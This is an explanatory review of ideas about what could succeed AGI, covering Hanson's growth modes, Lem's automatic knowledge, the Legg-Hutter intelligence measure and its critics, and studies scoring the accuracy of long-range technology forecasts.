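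Even a true merger might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes evolving as a unit from thinking as a single mind, and describes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the highest level, a person and an AI would share memories of events, and both could revise those memories and use them in many kinds of task. Researchers could test for this by checking whether changing the AI's record alters what the person later remembers, and vice versa. Shi considers the lower levels common or emerging, but judges that nobody has established the highest.

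### A faster kind of growth

The economist Robin Hanson began with growth figures and no particular technology in mind. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. These are the figures from his preferred model, as revised in 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed relative to previous mode |
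|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The last date looks late because the industrial revolution is very gradual in the model, and the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. Hanson then assumes the next speed-up will resemble one of the past three. Dividing 6.3 years by 144, 152 or 246 gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years of the change becoming noticeable than it had in the previous two million years.

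The three answers are close together, but three ratios are very little evidence. One of them compares economic output with the size of animals' brains. For most of history, the output figures are estimated from population, which is itself uncertain. Hanson also tried a model that adds up four exponential curves. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but gives a next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and four years.

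Hanson tested his preferred model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. The refitted model gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the start of industry's dominance in about 2060. It also predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

The years since then suggest the growth rate was also too high. When a new mode overtakes an old one in this model, the economy grows at the average of their two rates. For 2020, the model therefore implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years, or growth of 5.5 per cent a year. Before the pandemic, the world economy was growing at 3 to 4 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 20 years. If industry's true doubling time is 20 years, it grows only about 45 times as fast as farming did, and Hanson's method gives a next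 doubling time of between four weeks and five months. Even five months is shorter than Binder's seven months for industry run by robots.

There may also be no separate modes to extrapolate. *A note on historical economic growth* notes that growth could have accelerated continuously, in which case there is no particular historical reason to expect a new kind of economy. Hanson found that the simplest curve of continuous acceleration fitted much worse than his own model, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier. By December 2000, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

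Growth figures cannot show what would drive the next growth mode. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that it will be ems, computer emulations of particular human brains, which employers could copy without limit. He expects the economy to double in less than a month and the whole era to last only a year or two. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so the era would feel to them like one or two thousand years. He adds that something else may happen afterwards, but he doesn't know what.

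In a blog post, *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson notes that new ways of calculating and communicating appeared during each past era and helped make the next one possible. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and digital communication. He guesses that ems might likewise invent a language for expressing brain states directly, or better markets for pooling their beliefs, but he calls this a weak inference from three data points.

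### Knowledge without a thinker

The Polish novelist and philosopher Stanisław Lem came closest to proposing a successor that is not a mind. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he argued that science was heading for a crisis because knowledge was growing exponentially and the supply of scientists could not keep up. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, it grows about a thousandfold in 150 years. A country where one person in a thousand does research would then need everyone to be a scientist.

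One solution would be machines that think better than people. Lem also considered growing knowledge automatically, the way evolution does. Genes contain workable instructions for building an eye, although nothing in evolution understands optics. Lem imagined a process in which pieces of information combine and change at random, while a filter connected to the real world removes combinations that do not match the facts. People would collect what survived, and might get reliable predictions or working recipes without an explanation of why they worked.

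A small version of this already exists. NASA engineers used a program to evolve antenna designs by random variation and selection, and in 2006 they flew one, an oddly bent wire, on a group of small satellites. The program could test its designs in simulation because physicists already understood radio waves. Creating knowledge about something nobody understands would require real experiments to test the variations. Random variation would probably need a great many of these experiments, whereas an intelligent researcher can skip most of the bad ideas.

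Lem's process might also count as AI. The Legg-Hutter score measures only performance, so a process that found good solutions to enough kinds of problem would score as intelligent whether or not it understood anything. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding would call the process something new. On that view, the supply of tested knowledge would be the leading resource, and thinking would matter less.

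### How the proposals could be tested

Only Lem proposes something specific that would replace minds in the central role, and whether it would do so depends on how intelligence is defined. Hutter's society is a partial case because computing power could come to matter more than cleverness. Hanson's growth modes allow for something new, but the candidate he chose was emulated people.

| Proposal | What changes | Possible test |
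|---|---|---|
| Clarke's mechanical evolution | Intelligence increases | Look for AI systems that copy themselves and pass on useful changes without human selection |
| Kurzweil's sixth epoch | Intelligence spreads through space | None soon, since crossing the galaxy takes tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light |
| Hutter's computational society | Digital minds have it, and computing power may become the leading resource | Prove results about AIXI-like agents, or simulate small societies of them |
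| Turchin's metasystems | Controlled groups have it | Little to test, since most organisations already qualify |
| Rainey's human–AI individual | People and AI have it jointly | Check whether companies copied through AI resemble their parents and multiply at different rates |
| Hanson's ems | Copies of human minds have it | Emulate a small animal's brain and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
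| Hanson's next growth mode | Unspecified | Look for a part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest and does not slow down as it gets larger |
| Lem's automatic knowledge | Tested knowledge becomes the leading resource | Compare blind variation and selection with AI researchers on problems that nobody understands |

The test of a new growth mode might have worked in the past. According to Hanson, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Someone looking for unusually fast growth in 1800 could have noticed that science was becoming important, well before it transformed the economy. Someone doing the same search today would quickly find effective compute, which doubles about every three and a half months. That growth may slow, as it does in most fast-growing parts of an economy once they become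 large. But for now, AI itself is the clearest candidate for the next growth mode.

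## Do prevailing ideas of intelligence narrow what people imagine?

Most proposals for AGI's successor describe intelligence that is greater, faster or more widely shared, and very few replace it with something else. More intelligence may be what comes next, but the pattern could also come from how researchers define intelligence. If a definition allows only one kind of change, people who rely on it will tend to forecast that kind.

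### How the Legg-Hutter score works

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Nobody has to explain the goal in words, because the agent can tell from the reward how well it is doing.

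The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, including the task and its rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The definition admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
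- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth number is 58. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and an agent that also rejects needless complexity will usually score better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. But some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give infinitely many tasks equal weight and still get a meaningful average.

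Under these weights, narrow skill adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If the shortest program for the rules of chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is less intelligent than a crude program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one.

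### AIXI, the end of the scale

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones higher probability. Each observation makes some hypotheses more probable and others less. AIXI then works through every possible sequence of actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

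AIXI would take far too long to examine every possible future. Even with unlimited time, no program could calculate K for every environment, so the exact score cannot be computed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

AIXI does best on average, but a much weaker agent can beat it at a particular task. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who has not spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

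On this definition, a more intelligent successor to AGI is one with a higher score, and AIXI has the highest possible score. A new kind of network, a society of a billion agents and a merger of people with machines would each score somewhere below AIXI. Legg and Hutter find it hard to imagine a broader measure of performance, because theirs covers every well-defined task. They may be right about performance, but two successors with the same score could work in very different ways and be very different to live alongside.

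### When two agents change places

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the tasks have complexities of 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8:

A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.25

B: 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.225

A is the more intelligent agent. Swapping the complexities makes B the more intelligent one, although neither agent has changed. The table adds a third agent, C, which scores 0.95 and 0.85.

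| Complexity of the two tasks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 3 bits | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.344 |
| 3 bits and 2 bits | 0.1625 | 0.2625 | 0.331 |

Such a swap can happen because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Any general language can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length, so complexities in two languages never differ by more than a constant. But a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of language can alter the ranking, but expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitably odd language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum.

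A single ranking of uneven agents therefore depends on a decision about which tasks count most, which mathematics alone can't determine. But C ranks above A and B whatever the weights are, because it is better at both tasks. Superintelligence, as people usually define it, would have nearly this kind of lead over human experts. The difficulty arises with machines that are better at some things and worse at others, as every AI system so far has been.

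Even C's advantage could not extend to all computable tasks. For any computable agent, someone could design a game that rewards the moves that agent would make and punishes all others. An agent can lead on every task only within a limited set, such as the tasks people care about.

### A space of minds

The idea of a space of possible minds, which leaves more room for variety, goes back to the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued for exploring the many combinations of mental abilities and the designs behind them, rather than looking for one line between things with minds and things without. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the minds of people and animals, alien minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*,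 treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

Minds can differ in many ways and still be ranked by a single intelligence score. Forecasters who look only at the score will ask how intelligent the next system will be and not what kind of mind it will be. Shanahan, by contrast, asks how consciousness is distributed across the space of possible minds. Legg and Hutter consider consciousness relevant only if it affects performance, yet for many people, whether AGI's successor is conscious would be the most important fact about it.

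The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that thinking consists of many abilities, each with its own scale, so intelligence can't be measured on a single one. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody can rank squirrels, parrots and octopuses on a single scale. Kelly lists 26 kinds of possible minds, including one so slow that faster minds would not notice it and another that can build a greater mind but lacks the self-awareness to imagine one. Kelly expects machines to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine cannot beat specialised ones at everything.

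CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a Princeton blog, finds these arguments unconvincing. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could lead in all the important ones, just as an adult outperforms a toddler on nearly every mental test. A general system can also use specialised programs as tools, which avoids much of the trade-off. Kelly saw no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, but METR's time horizons have since grown that way, at least on software tasks. He admits that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure. His list is still useful because it describes possible successors that a forecaster using only one scale would be unlikely to think of.

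Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that combining many abilities into one number requires dividing them into categories and choosing weights, and that equally plausible choices could give very different results. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman insight in places and errors that few people would make. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture. Critics took this as proof that the program understood nothing, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that such programs respond consistently to features that people can't see.

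Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will pass through a humanlike stage before it surpasses human intelligence. Anyone waiting for a machine with a human's mix of strengths and weaknesses as a warning of superintelligence might never see such a machine.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle a new task. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, a person who learns a game in ten hours is more intelligent with respect to that game than one who needs a hundred, even if they end up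 equally good.

Chollet adds that this efficiency always applies to some range of tasks, and that the human range is narrow. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. They solve packing puzzles easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which allows a person to run, swim and climb but not to survive on Venus.

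Part of the argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem. All methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weights, because for each problem that suits a method there is another on which it does badly. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their score, which gives simple environments more weight. This defends the mathematics well but doesn't answer Chollet's point about people, who could still be specialists among simple environments. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale but explicitly allows for machines that learn more efficiently than people or over a wider range.

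Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary of an essay in which Chollet argues informally that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is now the bottleneck. On that view, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain much less than Good expected.

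The other argument is that efficiency has a maximum. Chollet, in a remark quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where the improvements eventually become marginal. In a guessing game, for example, even a superintelligence would need at least ten yes-or-no questions on average to find one of 1,024 equally likely objects, so a player who needs twelve can improve by a sixth at most. Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height but calls the remark mostly wrong. How much the maximum matters depends on how close people already are to it, which nobody knows for science or engineering. A perfect player could also play a million games at once, so a successor to AGI could be hardly more intelligent in Chollet's sense and still have vastly greater effects.

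### Intelligence as something social

Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence comes from the interaction of different perspectives and is not a single quantity. Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When these models work through a hard problem, their text resembles a debate between voices that question and correct one another. The researchers deliberately strengthened this debate and showed that it helps explain the models' greater accuracy. The debate also increased in models rewarded only for correct answers.

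Historical evidence indicates that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. They compare the next leap to the growth of a city, and warn that governments preoccupied with a single giant mind may try to prevent something that will never exist.

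The experiments support the claim that debate improves reasoning, but they are weak evidence against a single powerful mind because the debate took place inside one model. The historical examples are weak evidence too, since people could not copy or enlarge their brains and cooperation was the main way to do better. The social account is compatible with the Legg-Hutter score, because a society that receives observations and acts on them can be scored like any other agent. Forecasters who accepted the social account would mainly change what they study, giving rules, markets and institutions for AI agents as much attention as the agents themselves.

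### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no higher kind of mind than a person's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares this to the way a phone, given enough time and memory, can run any program that a supercomputer can. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is also all-or-nothing. A machine might have more speed and memory than an unaided person, but people can add both by using computers. He considers the claim that some truths would remain beyond people even with such help an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, an AGI would be a person, and anything that followed it would be a person with more speed and memory.

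Kelly objects that universality holds only for a machine with unlimited time and memory. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 32 million years to do what an H100 chip does in one second. Deutsch could reply that the person should use the chip, but then the chip does the calculating, and the person may learn the answer without understanding it.

Chollet disagrees more fundamentally. People become more general by working together and using tools, but he considers the gains gradual and well short of universality. Mathematics provides some support for Deutsch's view, since people who cannot picture four dimensions have proved many theorems about them. Nobody has produced an explanation that is beyond human understanding in principle, though it is hard to see how anyone would recognise one. Deutsch's claim therefore remains a philosophical argument that no experiment has tested.

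Each idea of intelligence makes some futures easier to imagine and excludes others or makes them seem unlikely:

| Idea of intelligence | What could follow AGI | What it excludes or makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| A single score | Systems ever closer to AIXI | Greater intelligence that never improves performance |
| A space of possible minds | Minds unlike any person or animal | Very little, though it casts doubt on a single next step |
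| Many separate abilities | A variety of specialised or uneven minds | One mind that is better at everything |
| Efficient learning | Machines that learn from less, or over a wider range | Endless growth in intelligence |
| A social process | Institutions made up of people and agents | One giant mind that improves itself alone |
| Universal explanation | People, perhaps artificial, with more speed and memory | Minds whose ideas people could never grasp |

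Kelly and Deutsch both reject the usual picture of superintelligence, Kelly because he thinks minds differ too much to rank, and Deutsch because he thinks they differ too little.

### The human level as a yardstick

The definitions of AGI and superintelligence both refer to human performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this standard shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people stop treating a task such as chess as a sign of intelligence once machines have mastered it. It is vague because nobody has settled how many strengths make up for how many weaknesses. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody uses them as the standard. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do on their measure of intelligence, and suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

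Prevailing ideas of intelligence probably do narrow what people imagine. Chollet observes that people readily see intelligence in language and tool use but miss it in an octopus's camouflage. Markets, companies and biological evolution also meet many definitions of intelligence, yet few people call them intelligent. If something that resembled a market more than a person succeeded AGI, it could become very powerful before anyone thought of it as AGI's successor.

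Chollet nevertheless considers a human frame of reference necessary, because human tasks are the only ones people can properly assess at present. There is also an economic reason to keep it, since people currently do the jobs that make up research and industry, and a machine that could do all of them would not have to wait for human help. The human level is therefore an important threshold for replacing people, even if it is an arbitrary point in the range of possible minds.

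Genewein and colleagues considered building this idea into their definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify if adding a large group of people to it barely changed its performance. They decided against it, partly because the test might be much harder to pass than their own. They also thought it would encourage people to forget that such a system would still need humans to direct it towards results that humans find worthwhile.

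### Does intelligence need a goal?

Legg and Hutter accept that something without a goal could be intelligent in an abstract sense. But nobody could observe that intelligence, and it would have no practical effect, so they include a reward in every environment.

The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence leaves out the choice of goals. An agent does not raise its score by asking whether its reward is worth having. The reward also has to come from outside, because an agent with full control over it could give itself the maximum forever. People partly choose what they want, and some of the largest changes in history came from such choices. The abolition of slavery changed what societies would accept, and a measure of problem-solving would not have detected it. Such a measure could also miss the most important change after AGI, if that change were in what people or machines wanted.

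Prediction also fits awkwardly with prevailing ideas of intelligence. After its first round of training, a language model can predict text but has no further aim. A future system might be valuable mainly for its predictions, with people supplying the goals.

Defenders of the score can answer that it already covers this case, since a task can reward accurate predictions. But almost any activity can be described as earning a reward, so the description is of little use to a forecaster. For example, describing a river as an agent rewarded for reaching the sea doesn't help anyone predict its course.

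### Is intelligence the source of all progress?

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." The usual objection is that experiments are slow, and advocates of rapid change reply that simulations could replace many of them. Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a cell would run more slowly than the cell.

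This point is strong in biology, where researchers often do not know which details they can safely omit. It is much weaker for planetary orbits, because a program can treat each planet as little more than a point and simulate a million years quickly. In pure mathematics there may be nothing to simulate or measure, and AI systems have proved major results by reasoning alone. How far thinking can go without new data therefore depends on the subject.

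The belief also affects what people expect to find after AGI. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from measurements that Tycho Brahe had collected over decades, and a cleverer astronomer with poor measurements could not have done the same. If intelligence became abundant, progress might depend mainly on other resources, such as good measurements. The leading technology could then be a new instrument, or a way of running a million experiments at once. AGI might well design it, but a forecaster who asked only how intelligent the next machine would be could easily miss it.

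### What a general measure can predict

A single score can reflect many different abilities. The Legg-Hutter score adds up performance on every computable task, so any ability that helps with one of them raises it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this set too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, though AIXI could then lose many of its guarantees. Psychologists also recognise both general and specialised abilities in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor g. A popular view now puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

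General capability has also proved useful for predicting AI progress. Developers replace tests as models outgrow them, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Forecasters can still compare them through benchmark stitching, which uses models that took several tests to link those tests and put everything on one scale. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met through opponents they share. The combined scale is informative only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and so far they mostly have. Genewein and colleagues consider this scale a sound basis for extrapolation.

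But this pattern comes from models built in broadly similar ways and trained on much the same text, and it may not hold for other kinds of system. Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, for example, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this does not give them the wider abilities that may go with a high score in people. A general score is a reasonable guide to the next model of a familiar type, but for a new kind of successor, forecasters would first have to test its abilities separately to find out which ones go together.

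## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

A forecast of what will follow AGI is a long-range technology forecast, and many earlier forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates. People who have checked them disagree widely about how accurate they were. Estimates of the share of the forecaster Ray Kurzweil's predictions that came true range from 3 to 86 per cent. Some of this spread reflects differences between the predictions, but much of it comes from how people score them.

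### Why the record is hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. Most arguments rely on a few forecasts picked for being strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. Larger collections of forecasts avoid this problem but have others.

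The most basic problem in judging these forecasts is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how often a forecast must be right to count as reliable. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

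People can disagree about how accurate even a precise forecast was. In 1972 someone predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast overstated the level by only 3 per cent. But only the increase since 1972 needed forecasting, and the forecast overstated that by about a quarter.

Few past forecasters said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result for a person who claimed 50 per cent confidence and a bad one for a person who claimed 90. Where forecasters do give probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score, the average of

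(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

A success rate also means little without a baseline, such as a simple trend line or a poll of educated people at the time. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. The software engineer Dan Luu, in an essay on futurists' records, attributes this mostly to Caplan's habit of betting against unlikely events. Betting this way takes good judgement but would never produce an early forecast of a major change. Most old forecasting exercises have no baseline, and the forecasters had little reason to try hard for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser can tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check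 the forecasts.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised.

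About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The rate was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and no higher than 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were near the bottom. Wording mattered here too, because the experts agreed most about clear items such as the satellite broadcasts and least about vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit.

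Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, they should have expected at least 83 of the hundred to come true. This counts against a charitable reading that Muehlhauser (2016) considers in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, that they meant only that most of the items had a good chance.

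If they had expressed this overconfidence by giving every item a 90 per cent chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent each time. The list would have served a reader fairly well as a set of serious possibilities, particularly in computing, but would have badly misled anyone who planned on nearly all of it.

### Right about the technology or right about the date

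Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, collected forecasts from many sources and examined which features were associated with success. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they included only forecasts that specified a technology, an event and a time frame. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

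By this test, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. The test allows a wider margin of error for longer forecasts, so the drop is not simply due to judging them by a fixed margin. Of the nine features Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecast horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, even though people often accuse technology forecasters of optimism.

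Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists assessed whether each technology existed. A forecast earned full marks if any country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use by 2020, and partial credit if it was partly right. The average mark was 0.76.

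The table compares these results with another 30-year exercise that Kott and Perconti describe.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | 33 | Average expert rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon from the predicted year | 14% |
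| Military technologies in Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Scenarios for mental health care, 1981 | 30 | Correct call on whether the scenario occurred | 72% |

Different scoring rules could explain much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Kott and Perconti in effect scored whether a technology arrived by the forecast date, while Fye and colleagues scored whether the forecaster got the date roughly right. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the weapon arrived 15 years early and their margin was seven and a half years.

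Some of the military predictions were also easy. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force had introduced such a missile a few years earlier. In two cases the list includes both a prediction and roughly its opposite, such as that electromagnetic guns would and would not be available on aircraft, so one of the pair was almost certain to succeed. But Kott and Perconti also made the forecasters' task harder by treating statements that something was possible as predictions that it would happen. They acknowledge that the score depends on how accuracy is defined. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) gives it as "76% or better". The score is 89 per cent on one of their looser measures, which is whether a forecast pointed to a field where research has advanced and continues.

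The mental health exercise shows why a baseline matters. The forecasters expected nine of its 18 scenarios and did not expect the other nine, and they were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The result is therefore some evidence of skill, but weaker than the 72 per cent suggests.

In all three of the larger studies, forecasts about information technology did better than others. They scored 80 per cent in Albright's study, against 50 or less for other fields, and 0.87 in Kott and Perconti's, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots but could not explain it from their data. Albright suggests that computing had steady trends already visible in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of machine intelligence itself, but less so for forecasts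 of the spacecraft and nanotechnology it might produce.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

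The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. The last column is the score for answering every question with the overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Topic | Specialists | Others | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.077 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Both groups beat the baseline on both topics. Specialists were clearly more accurate than the other group on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy fell with time, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

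This is the best evidence that people can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but there is little of it. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They made about one nuclear judgement a minute, and the scale forced them to round small probabilities to 0 or 10 per cent. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The specialists' advantage also depended partly on chance, since it would have grown if Iran had built a bomb and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

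Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear weapons were already more than 40 years old when the first group answered, so the forecasters had to predict who would adopt a known technology, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. To test this, Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check the past predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought studying these three would avoid selecting people for having been right, because they were famous for their stories. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found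 about technology and its effects.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its success rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as failures.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
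| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

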